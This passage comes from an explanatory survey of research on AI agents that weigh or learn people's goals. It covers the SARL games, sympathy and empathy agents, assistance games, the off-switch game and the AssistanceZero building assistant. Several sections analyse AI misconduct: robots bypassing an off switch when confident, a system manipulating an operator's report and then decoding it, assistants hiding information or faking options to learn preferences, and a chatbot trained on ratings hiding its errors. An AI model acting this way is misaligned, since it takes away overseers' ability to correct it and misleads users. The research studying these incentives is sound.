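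In the road game, two vehicles start at opposite ends of a single-track road and have to change places. One must pull into a lower row to let the other pass. Both players lose 100 points if they collide. A player gains 30 points for arriving and loses 1 for any other step. The 470 participants were recruited online and each played once. The scores for the first five agents in the table come from an earlier study by Shapira and Azaria, so the agents may not have faced quite the same mix of players.

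| Agent in the road game | Agent's mean score | Person's mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | −2.29 | −0.86 |
| Aggressive | −16.27 | −18.40 |
| Semi-aggressive | −60.97 | −62.11 |
| Random | −59.40 | −57.62 |
| Plans with a human model, own score only (β = 1) | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| Same, with equal weights (β = 0.5) | −2.35 | −4.09 |
| SARL (β = 0.13) | 15.87 | 17.12 |

SARL did best by a wide margin, and so did the people who played with it. They also rated it the least aggressive and most generous of the agents. Crashing instead of arriving lowers the score by 130 points, so a modest change in how often crashes happen moves the averages a lot. The 18-point gap between SARL and the agent with equal weights is roughly what one extra crash in every seven games would produce.

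Cooperation is harder to sustain in the cleaning game, because one player can leave the work to the other. Two players share a grid with five pieces of dirt. Each starts with 50 points, loses 5 for moving and 1 for staying put, and receives 100 once all the dirt is gone, regardless of who cleaned it. Another 412 people played on one of three maps. The scores appear to be in hundreds of points.

| Agent in the cleaning game | Agent's mean score | Person's mean score |
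|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Goes to the closest dirt | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Goes to the farthest dirt it can reach first | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Plans the shortest route round all the dirt | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Random | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Trained with a human model, own score only | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| SARL (β = 0.419, 0.74 and 0.615 on the three maps) | 1.19 | 0.64 |

The agent trained on its own score used a model that predicted people's moves with 81 to 87 percent accuracy. It ended up with almost the same scores as the agent that never moves. Whatever it did, it left the person with the burden of cleaning up, which is a clear case of a system predicting people's behavior and using those predictions against them.

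Giving the person's utility some weight raised the agent's own score by 0.09 and the person's by 0.53, but the person still did better with the agent that cleaned by the shortest route. On a seven-point scale of selfishness, players rated SARL, the agent that gave the person weight, at 5.37, compared with 6.13 for the agent trained only on its own score and 3.07 for the shortest-route cleaner.

Shapira and Azaria suggest that people punished selfish partners by refusing to work. Players stayed put 9.1 times per game with the agent that never moves, 8.8 times with the one trained on its own score, and 1.21 times with SARL. However, games with an unhelpful partner probably last longer, giving players more turns to stay put, so punishment may explain only part of the difference.

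### When the formula stops protecting the person

If the person's outcome has no correlation with the agent's, ρ is 0, β is 1, and the agent ignores the person entirely. For example, if Ruth's bowl has no effect on how many pans the robot gets to wash, the formula gives the robot no reason to keep it in one piece. A negative ρ would push β above 1 and make the agent accept a loss to leave the person worse off, which Shapira and Azaria rule out by keeping β between 0 and 1. The formula therefore gives no weight to the people who most need protection from a selfish agent, those whose losses don't harm the agent.

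At the other extreme, when ρ exceeds μ, the formula gives a negative β, which the limit raises to 0. The agent should then pursue only the person's utility. When Shapira and Azaria tried this in the road game, the agent moved down into the lower row to get out of the way and stayed there forever. When the person arrived, they were directly above the agent, which could never reach its own destination.

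The formula predicts this badly. The expected return at the best β exceeds the return at β = 0 by μβ²/2 times the gap between H and L, which is less than 1 percent of the gap when β is 0.13. According to the formula, it should hardly have mattered whether the agent gave its own utility a weight of 0.13 or 0, but in the game this determined whether it ever arrived. The correlation came from games in which both players were trying to get across, so it gave little information about an agent that had stopped trying.

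The best β also depends heavily on the assumption that accuracy falls by exactly half. Shapira and Azaria considered letting accuracy fall to zero for a fully selfish agent, which would halve the best β. If accuracy fell by only a quarter, the best β would double. On the first cleaning map, where they used 0.419, these changes would give 0.21 and 0.84, so whether the person makes up most of the agent's goal or a small part of it depends on a guess about the human model.

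The weighted sum also depends on the units of utility. Recording the person's utility in pence instead of pounds makes it count a hundred times as much, whereas a correlation would not change. This problem did not arise in the games because both players' rewards were in the same points. The agent in the games also had the person's reward function, which a real system would have to learn. Azaria points out that people may not fully know their own utility function, or may misreport it to get better treatment.

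The experiments show that giving some weight to the person's utility can work better than giving it none, even by the agent's own measure. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because on each map the cleaning game compared full selfishness with only one value of β.

### Sympathy for a partner whose reward is unknown

An agent can also give weight to others' rewards when its own reward doesn't encourage this. In 2022 Manisha Senadeera and colleagues proposed a *sympathy framework*, in which an agent infers another agent's rewards from the other's behaviour and trains on a weighted average of those rewards and its own. The weight depends on how much each agent stands to gain or lose. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) changes how the agent infers those rewards. A network redraws the scene the other agent faces so that the learner would act in it as the other agent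 did. If the other agent chases red pellets and the learner wants blue ones, the network may recolour the red pellets blue. The learner then applies its own value function to the redrawn scene, which also keeps both sets of rewards on a similar scale.

The tests used small grids in which the other agent was a program with a fixed policy. In two of the games, the learner could step on a button to open a door for the other agent, but lost 1 point for doing so. In the other two, it could harm the other agent and earn 10 points. EMOTE opened the door about as often as the earlier sympathy agent, or more often, and did less harm than either that agent or a selfish one. In one of the games that allowed harm, it won less often than the selfish agent.

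Comparing the two versions shows how much the agent's behavior depends on correctly inferring what the other agent wants. In one harmful game, the earlier agent did not infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and it did nearly as much harm as the selfish agent. In one of the door games, it wrongly inferred that the other agent disliked having the door opened.

Correctly inferring another agent's utility doesn't remove the incentive to harm it. Suppose the learner gains 10 points by harming the other agent and correctly infers that the other agent loses 50, as the learner would if harmed itself. If the learner gives its own reward a fixed weight w and the other agent's reward a weight of 1 − w, harm is worth 10w − 50(1 − w), which is positive whenever w is above 5/6. For any w above zero, a large enough gain would make harm worthwhile.

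### Putting oneself in the other's place

The agent in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) imagines swapping places with another agent and estimates how good that position would be for itself, rather than inferring the other's utility. It then mixes this estimate with its own value. A *selfishness* setting determines the mix, and at 1 only the agent's own value counts.

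In the main test, a simulated robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in operation. Either can harm the other in a collision, and harming the cat removes the only danger in the room. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found ways to survive without harming it. The robot didn't have to be told that collisions were bad for the cat, because it knew from experience that they were bad for itself.

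In a second test, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, and each one after that was worth 0.1 less than the one before. The nine batteries are therefore worth 5.4 points if one collector takes them all, and 7.4 if the two split them five and four. Rewards were most equal when the robot gave equal weight to its own reward and the human's. At a selfishness of 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human.

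The method assumes that what is bad for the robot is bad for everyone. This is reasonable for collisions but much less so for food or company. Bussmann and colleagues mention that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into the wall, which a cat would not enjoy. They also hand-coded the place-swapping and let the robot know where the cat was even when it was out of sight.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents learn more of this for themselves. Each agent fits a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happening to the others. The experiments measured cooperation among simulated agents, not harm avoided. In a game called Clean Up, agents earn points by eating apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans a river for no reward. Agents that saw the others' true rewards and simply valued the others' gains collected 1,530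 apples in total, but the two lowest earners did 96 percent of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. Agents that judged the others by their own reward and disliked inequality collected about 12 percent fewer apples, but each collected roughly a fifth of the apples and did roughly a fifth of the cleaning.

Access to other agents' true rewards could even make things worse. In another game, agents could fire a beam that took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead, because this narrows the gap. When agents with this dislike could see each other's true rewards, they either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total fell to −1,935. Every agent's goal included the others' rewards, but an agent that had fallen behind met its goal better when the others earned less.

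Mohamed and colleagues also tested what happens when the agents' values differ, by having two of the five agents in Clean Up value an apple at 2 points instead of 1. Agents that judged the others by their own reward still shared more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards, and their total was similar. But under every method, the two agents that valued apples more got about as many apples as the others.

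## What changes when the person's utility is the system's goal and the system is unsure of it?

A system that gives a person's utility some weight can still sacrifice it for a large enough gain of its own. In an *assistance game*, the person's utility is the system's whole goal, so the system has no separate gain to sacrifice it for. But only the person knows that utility at the start, so the system has to learn its goal while pursuing it.

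### Two players with one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for a person and a robot. It has these parts:

- the states S, actions and transition function T of a Markov decision process, except that the next state depends on both the person's action a_H and the robot's action a_R
- a set Θ of possible parameters θ, each of which stands for one thing the person might want
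- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players share
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over states and parameters
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, chance draws a state and a θ from P₀. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't, though both know P₀. At each step both players see the state, choose an action and earn the same reward, and each sees what the other did. The robot never observes the reward itself. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected return,

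E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ].

In an assistance game, the robot shares the person's reward rather than copying her wants. If it watched a coffee drinker and simply adopted her utility function, it would try to get coffee for itself. Instead, it tries to get coffee for her, because its goal is to maximize her utility, and that goal stays the same however its estimate of θ changes.

### How a fixed human model simplifies the problem

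Once the designers choose a human model, Ruth counts as part of the robot's environment in the calculations. Her behaviour depends on the visible state of the kitchen and on the hidden θ, much as a fridge's behaviour depends on a thermostat the robot cannot see.

This leaves the robot with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a problem with one decision-maker and some hidden information. The robot updates its belief about θ after each of Ruth's actions, as it did after the cup of tea, and picks the policy with the best average result across the possible values of θ. That average includes the value of what the robot expects to learn, so an action that achieves nothing by itself, such as asking a question, can be the best one.

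Working out Ruth's best policy at the same time is harder. For two cooperating players who each have private information, general methods take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. They imagine a coordinator who tells the robot what to do and gives the person an instruction for each possible θ. This turns the game into a problem with one decision-maker and |S| × |Θ| hidden states. But if θ could take ten values and the person had five actions, the coordinator would still have to consider 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sets of instructions at every step.

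*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything about the game. The method also works when the person is modelled as less than perfectly rational. In the larger games it made solvable, the person's best policy was to teach, and the robot's was to interpret her actions as teaching.

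### Learning first and optimising afterwards

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, and that the robot optimises its estimate of her utility only after she has finished. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a two-phase assistance game and show that these strategies can perform poorly.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. She makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

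Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, they are worth 1. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it then concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

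A person who understands the robot therefore has a reason to break the robot's assumption about her. An experiment tested how much this matters in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstration designed to teach also visited the other good areas, and it led to better results on every measure. The robot ran the same learning algorithm both times, but the teacher was a program that knew the algorithm, and people may know less about how the robot learns.

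Separating the phases also means that the robot's uncertainty about the goal stops protecting a person once the robot can no longer learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when no more evidence can arrive, the robot should act as if θ equalled its average estimate, so being unsure makes no difference to what it does.

### The argument against gaming

When the proxy is a count of thumbs-up, each one raises the reward, whatever caused it. In an assistance game, a thumbs-up is only evidence about θ. The argument that this discourages gaming has five steps:

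1. The reward depends on what happens in the kitchen and on what Ruth wants. Her approval of the result adds nothing to it.
2. θ is fixed, so the robot cannot earn more by making her easier to please.
3. The Cover-up policy, which hides dirty pans in the cupboards, therefore scores −4, its value to Ruth. Its seven thumbs-up count for nothing.
4. Fooling her also has a cost, since a thumbs-up for hidden pans tells the robot little about θ.
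5. Better information about θ is valuable whenever it might change what the robot does. Asking, waiting and deferring are worthwhile if the expected improvement is greater than the cost in time and bother.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception. The five steps support a narrower claim, that fooling the person gains the robot nothing *in itself*. The robot could still have reason to deceive her if doing so would lead her to act in a way that served θ, or that the robot wrongly calculated would serve θ. The second step is also a substantial assumption about people, whose wants do change.

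*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference from feedback training. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas the ticket-booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to hide its errors.

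### Whether to leave the off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a robot should defer to a person as a single decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, without consulting her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.

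Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.

A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only when it is good for her, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. She stops the robot exactly when the action would do harm, so a robot whose only goal is her utility has no reason to prevent her from stopping it.

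If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e = 7 − 11.5e.

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 2.5, only while her error rate e is below 4.5 / 11.5, or about 0.39. At an error rate of 0.5, her decision is a coin toss, so the robot learns nothing about her utility when she presses the switch, and deferring is worth only 1.25.

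Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who makes no mistakes. It strictly gains if it assigns some probability to its planned action being good and some to it being bad. Even when the payoffs stay the same, the size of the gain depends heavily on how unsure the robot is.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate below which deferring is better |
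|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 7 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 9 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | None |

A robot that learns quickly will therefore stop deferring to people who make even occasional mistakes. This is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. It is much more worrying when the robot is 99 percent sure of something false, because it will override someone who is wrong only one time in fifty.

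They also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets an action of value U go ahead, and let C be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of deferring over the robot's next-best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

The slope π′ measures how much more readily she allows an action as its value to her rises. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her decisions track her interests. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random.

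Designers can't solve the problem by making every robot extremely unsure. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more available actions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that learns from a preference the person communicates. It proves that if the person's rationality is limited, the robot must have some uncertainty or it will disable the switch. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, since the robot in the first row of the table is quite unsure and still bypasses anyone whose error rate is above 0.39.

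The game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation. If the robot could instead disable the switch and run a test that reveals U but lowers its payoff by 1 point, it would get 7 − 1 = 6. That is more than it would get by deferring to anyone who errs more than about 9 percent of the time. The robot would still serve the person's utility, but she could no longer stop it if the test were faulty.

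### A faultless person who lacks information

Even a perfectly rational person may not know everything relevant to her decision. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), someone wants an assistant to delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The assistant's code works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or do nothing, which is worth 0.

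Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each of the four combinations is equally likely.

| Computer | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +4 | −6 |
| Version 2 | −2 | +6 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about which code it has. If she has version 1, saying yes is worth −1 on average, so she says no. If she has version 2, it is worth 2, so she says yes, and the overall average is 1. The assistant does better by running version 1 code without asking and asking only when it has version 2 code. She can then infer from being asked that it has version 2 code, and the average rises to 2.

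So the assistant sometimes bypasses a faultless person whose goal it shares, because asking is the only signal it can send. If it could describe the code in words, it could ask every time and they would average 2.5.

### Distorting an answer in order to decode it

In the file example, the assistant correctly predicts how the person will respond. A different problem arises when its prediction is wrong. An assistance game penalises a system for misjudging what a person wants, but not for distorting what she says she wants, provided the system can undo the distortion.

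*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) builds a counterexample from this. An operator wants one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The system can first manipulate the operator or leave them alone. It then hears the operator's report and picks an option. It is unsure which of two models of the operator is correct. In the first, manipulation makes the operator report the next number up, or 0 if they want 2. In the second, the operator reports truthfully whatever the system does.

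A system that leaves the operator alone and follows the report gets an expected utility of 2/3 under both models. But if the system leans towards the model in which manipulation works, its best policy is to manipulate the operator and then reverse the shift. A manipulated operator who wants option 1 reports 2, so the system subtracts one and picks option 1. If the system is right about the operator, this policy gets an expected utility above 2/3. If the operator reports truthfully despite the manipulation, the system changes an accurate answer and picks the wrong option every time. Its expected utility is then −2/3, whereas switching it off would have given 0.

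How confident the system must be before it manipulates the operator depends on what it would gain. If successful manipulation were worth 1, the expected value of manipulating at confidence p would be p − (2/3)(1 − p), which exceeds 2/3 once p is above 0.8. So a properly cautious system would often leave the operator alone, but one that started out too confident in the wrong human model would not.

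The assumption that the system knows how people respond to it is false. The reward still depends on θ, and the system still tries to serve the operator. But the system uses its model of the human to interpret all evidence about θ, so an error in that model distorts what it learns from any question it might ask. Carey and Everitt add that an inaccurate prior can lead a system to ignore corrections it should have followed.

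Stopping when the person would be better off is different from stopping when she says so. A chatbot could manipulate a user into giving the wrong instruction about whether to end the conversation, then do the opposite of what she says. It would then stop exactly when she wants it to. But if she simply wanted the chatbot to do as told, the same policy would be worth −1, and shutting it down would be worth 0. A chatbot that didn't manipulate her and did as it was told would be safe in both cases.

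Carey and Everitt therefore propose adding three constraints. The system must obey a request to shut down, must make sure that the person makes this request whenever she needs to, and must be harmless to switch off. They prove that a policy meeting all three leaves the person no worse off, on average, than under a neutral baseline. As they admit, checking the last two conditions exactly would require her true utility function, and designers who had that would have much less need for an off switch.

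### Hiding things for the person's benefit

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that has a correct model of the person and completely shares their goal would ever reduce what the person can see. An action *interferes with observations* if another action available to the assistant would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but left the person better informed.

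Emmons and colleagues don't call this deception. A person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it, so her beliefs remain accurate on average but become less certain. Real users seldom know an assistant's policy, so they may still be misled.

Interference can be useful when the assistant knows something it cannot communicate any other way. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a software package. There are six, but only two work with the rest of her system, and only the assistant knows which. If it lists all six, she has a one-in-three chance of picking one that works. If it removes the other four, any version she picks will work. The paper proves that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires this kind of interference.

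But the shortened list is informative to anyone who knows how the assistant shortened it. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than its separate actions. An assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything if the person also plays her best policy, and neither does one that can freely tell her what it knows. They note that in practice messages take time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

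Another of their examples looks more like a trick. A person is choosing between two computers for a job and weakly prefers one maker to the other. She has a strong preference about whether to use a machine with graphics chips, but today's choice wouldn't reveal it because both machines have only ordinary processors. The assistant will have to make that choice for her later. If it makes one of the two machines appear to have graphics chips, it can learn her preference from which one she picks.

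This works because she picks whichever option looks better and doesn't use her choice to send a message. The assistant's incentive to lie disappears if the two can talk freely or have agreed on a code. The incentive is still odd in a system whose appeal is that it has no reason to deceive anyone. She does benefit, because the lie leaves her with, at worst, a slightly worse machine today and improves the assistant's later decisions. Even so, many people would object to the method, and a reward that counts only the machines doesn't account for that objection.

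The remaining reason for interference is human error. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values the better one at the average, 4.

| What she reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected utility |
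|---|---|---|
| Manual, better setting worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, average of both cases | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary makes her more careful when little is at stake and only slightly less careful when a lot is. Emmons and colleagues explain that a long manual is easier to misread, which is plausible, but their formula doesn't include document length. The gain comes entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when their options are close in value. The paper has no experiment with people to test whether real users would do better with the summary.

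In another simulation, a person chose among five products, and the assistant could hide some of them. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, one that the person could see and one that the assistant could sometimes see. When the assistant could see none of its numbers, hiding any product made the outcome worse. When it could see its number for two of the products, hiding some helped, but hiding too many kept the person from using what she knew. If she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her, even though it knew less than she did.

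In all these examples, interference helps the person because the assistant shares her goal and has an accurate model of how she decides. An observer who saw only that the assistant hides products couldn't tell whether it was helping a careless shopper or had badly underestimated a careful one. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. An override would help the careful shopper, but only if the disclosure were reliable.

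### Learning to play well together

The results so far describe optimal play but don't show whether anyone could find it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for a repeated version of the game. In each of T rounds, the person has a preference θ and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

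Simply trying every pair of policies is hopeless. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs. The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*,

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward earned).

They set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Their algorithms keep this regret to roughly T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63 percent of what the best fixed policies would have earned. The bound on the average shortfall per round below that level shrinks as T^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows only as T^(1/2), and the same improvement takes 100 times as many rounds. They also prove that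 no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 percent unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

These are strong results about computation, but they assume away much of the difficulty of reward gaming. They assume that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. Nobody can supply that number in Ruth's kitchen, and using her rating instead would bring back the proxy. The theorem also requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm. All the preferences are fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. The researchers prove that learning faces fundamental limits when later preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

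### Games solved in one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which one action by the person is enough to reveal her goal. Its example is a block-building task in which two blocks are already stacked and the person and the robot each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

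Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 0.2, and the person puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reasons that someone building A would certainly do this, while someone building B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

That is still below one half, so the system puts its block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the system puts its block at the side and still completes B. Whenever its initial belief in A is below 1/3, she has no way to get shape A. Assuming she is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already treats her as perfectly rational.

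The method adds another layer of reasoning. A person who wants B and knows how the ordinary robot learns would put her block on top, because the robot would then be certain she wants B. If she put it at the side, a slightly unreliable robot might add another side block and spoil the shape. A robot that reasons this way therefore becomes certain of A as soon as she puts a block at the side.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* if this reasoning gives every goal its own signals, with no overlap, and the person loses no utility by sending them. They prove that one round of this reasoning then solves the whole game optimally. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has. They call the robot *corrigible*, meaning open to correction, because the person can now obtain either shape whatever the robot believed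 at first.

This works only if she knows the code. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that such communication can perform arbitrarily badly if the person's way of encoding her wants doesn't match the robot's way of decoding them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern but reply that their robot is more responsive to people however accurate its model is. Their own example allows a check. The table gives the average points when shape A is the goal 20 percent of the time.

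| Robot | Person ignores the robot when choosing | Person signals as the method expects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method | 1.2 | 2 |

Someone who wants B and sees no difference between the two positions will put her block at the side half the time, and the new robot will then confidently build towards A. The new robot does better than the ordinary one only if people signal as expected more than half the time. The tests of the method were calculations with a simulated person, so they don't show how often real people would signal as expected.

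## Do assistants that learn people's goals cooperate better in experiments?

For years, researchers solved assistance games only for toy problems, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the games in earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Their own house-building game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, and they tested their assistant for it with real people.

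### Guessing the plan of a house

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air. The player sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the player's actions. The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

Laidlaw and colleagues think that the standard training algorithm failed at this game because it had to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching ahead through possible moves. Such a search needs to know what each move leads to and how much it is worth. In the building game these depend on the player's next move and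 on the hidden plan, so a neural network makes four predictions from the history of the game:

- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come
- which kind of block the plan has in each cell
- what the player will do next.

To choose an action, the program simulates ways the game could continue. At each step, it picks an action that the network favours or that has scored well so far, and samples the player's move from its prediction of what the player will do. It scores the two moves by averaging over the plans it considers possible. When it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, it uses the network's estimate of future reward instead of simulating the rest of the game, then updates the value of every action that led there. It usually takes the action it has explored most.

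Averaging over plans makes the assistant cautious. Suppose the network predicts an 80 percent chance that an empty cell should hold stone and a 20 percent chance that it should stay empty. A correct block scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so placing stone has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the chance of stone were only 40 percent, the expected score would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to wait until the player's moves made the plan clearer.

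After each batch of games, the network learns to predict the plans and player moves it has just seen, and to favour the actions that the search chose. It tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers penalised large changes in its predictions about earlier games. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25 to 18 percent. The search mattered mainly during training, since the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched it off for testing.

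### Choosing a simulated player

The assistant trained for about eight million steps, too many for a human partner, so it needed a model of a human to play with. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight such models. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Three imitated recordings of 18 games. Five people played these games, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. The other three models combined imitation with a search for reward, so they moved like a person but made fewer aimless mistakes.

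In the table, a lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to the moves that real people made when building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
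| Real players | | 80% |

The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. This is a problem for the many methods that assume people are Boltzmann-rational, although the assumption may be less inaccurate when someone chooses between two drinks than among thousands of ways to place a block. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the model that combined imitation with search.

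### What the building assistant achieved

The main simulation compared AssistanceZero with two assistants built like today's language models. One learned to predict players' moves from 10,000 simulated games and, like an autocomplete tool, acted when it was confident about the next move. The other had further training to imitate the human assistant in the recordings.

| Assistant | House finished | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
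|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Predicts the player's moves | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated player about 27 percent of the work. In the study with people, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it broke the other wrong ones itself.

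Laidlaw and colleagues don't compare their assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method they want to replace. They explain that raters would have to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and that it is hard to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. They also note that imitation alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. These are reasonable reasons, but an assistant trained by imitation isn't trying to raise an approval rating, so outperforming it doesn't show that assistance games prevent reward gaming. The imitation baseline was also fairly weak, since it had only nine recorded games of a human assistant to learn from.

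AssistanceZero also had little opportunity for gaming, because its training reward came from the true plan and not from the player's opinion. The assistant had to infer each plan during play, but calculating the reward didn't require inferring anyone's goals. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending this to chatbots by having a second language model judge the result against a written description of the user's task, or by running hidden tests on code. An assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user unless it could also fool the judge.

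### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that is unsure of a goal can ask about it, but people tire of questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that requires no training and lets a language model estimate whether a question is worth asking.

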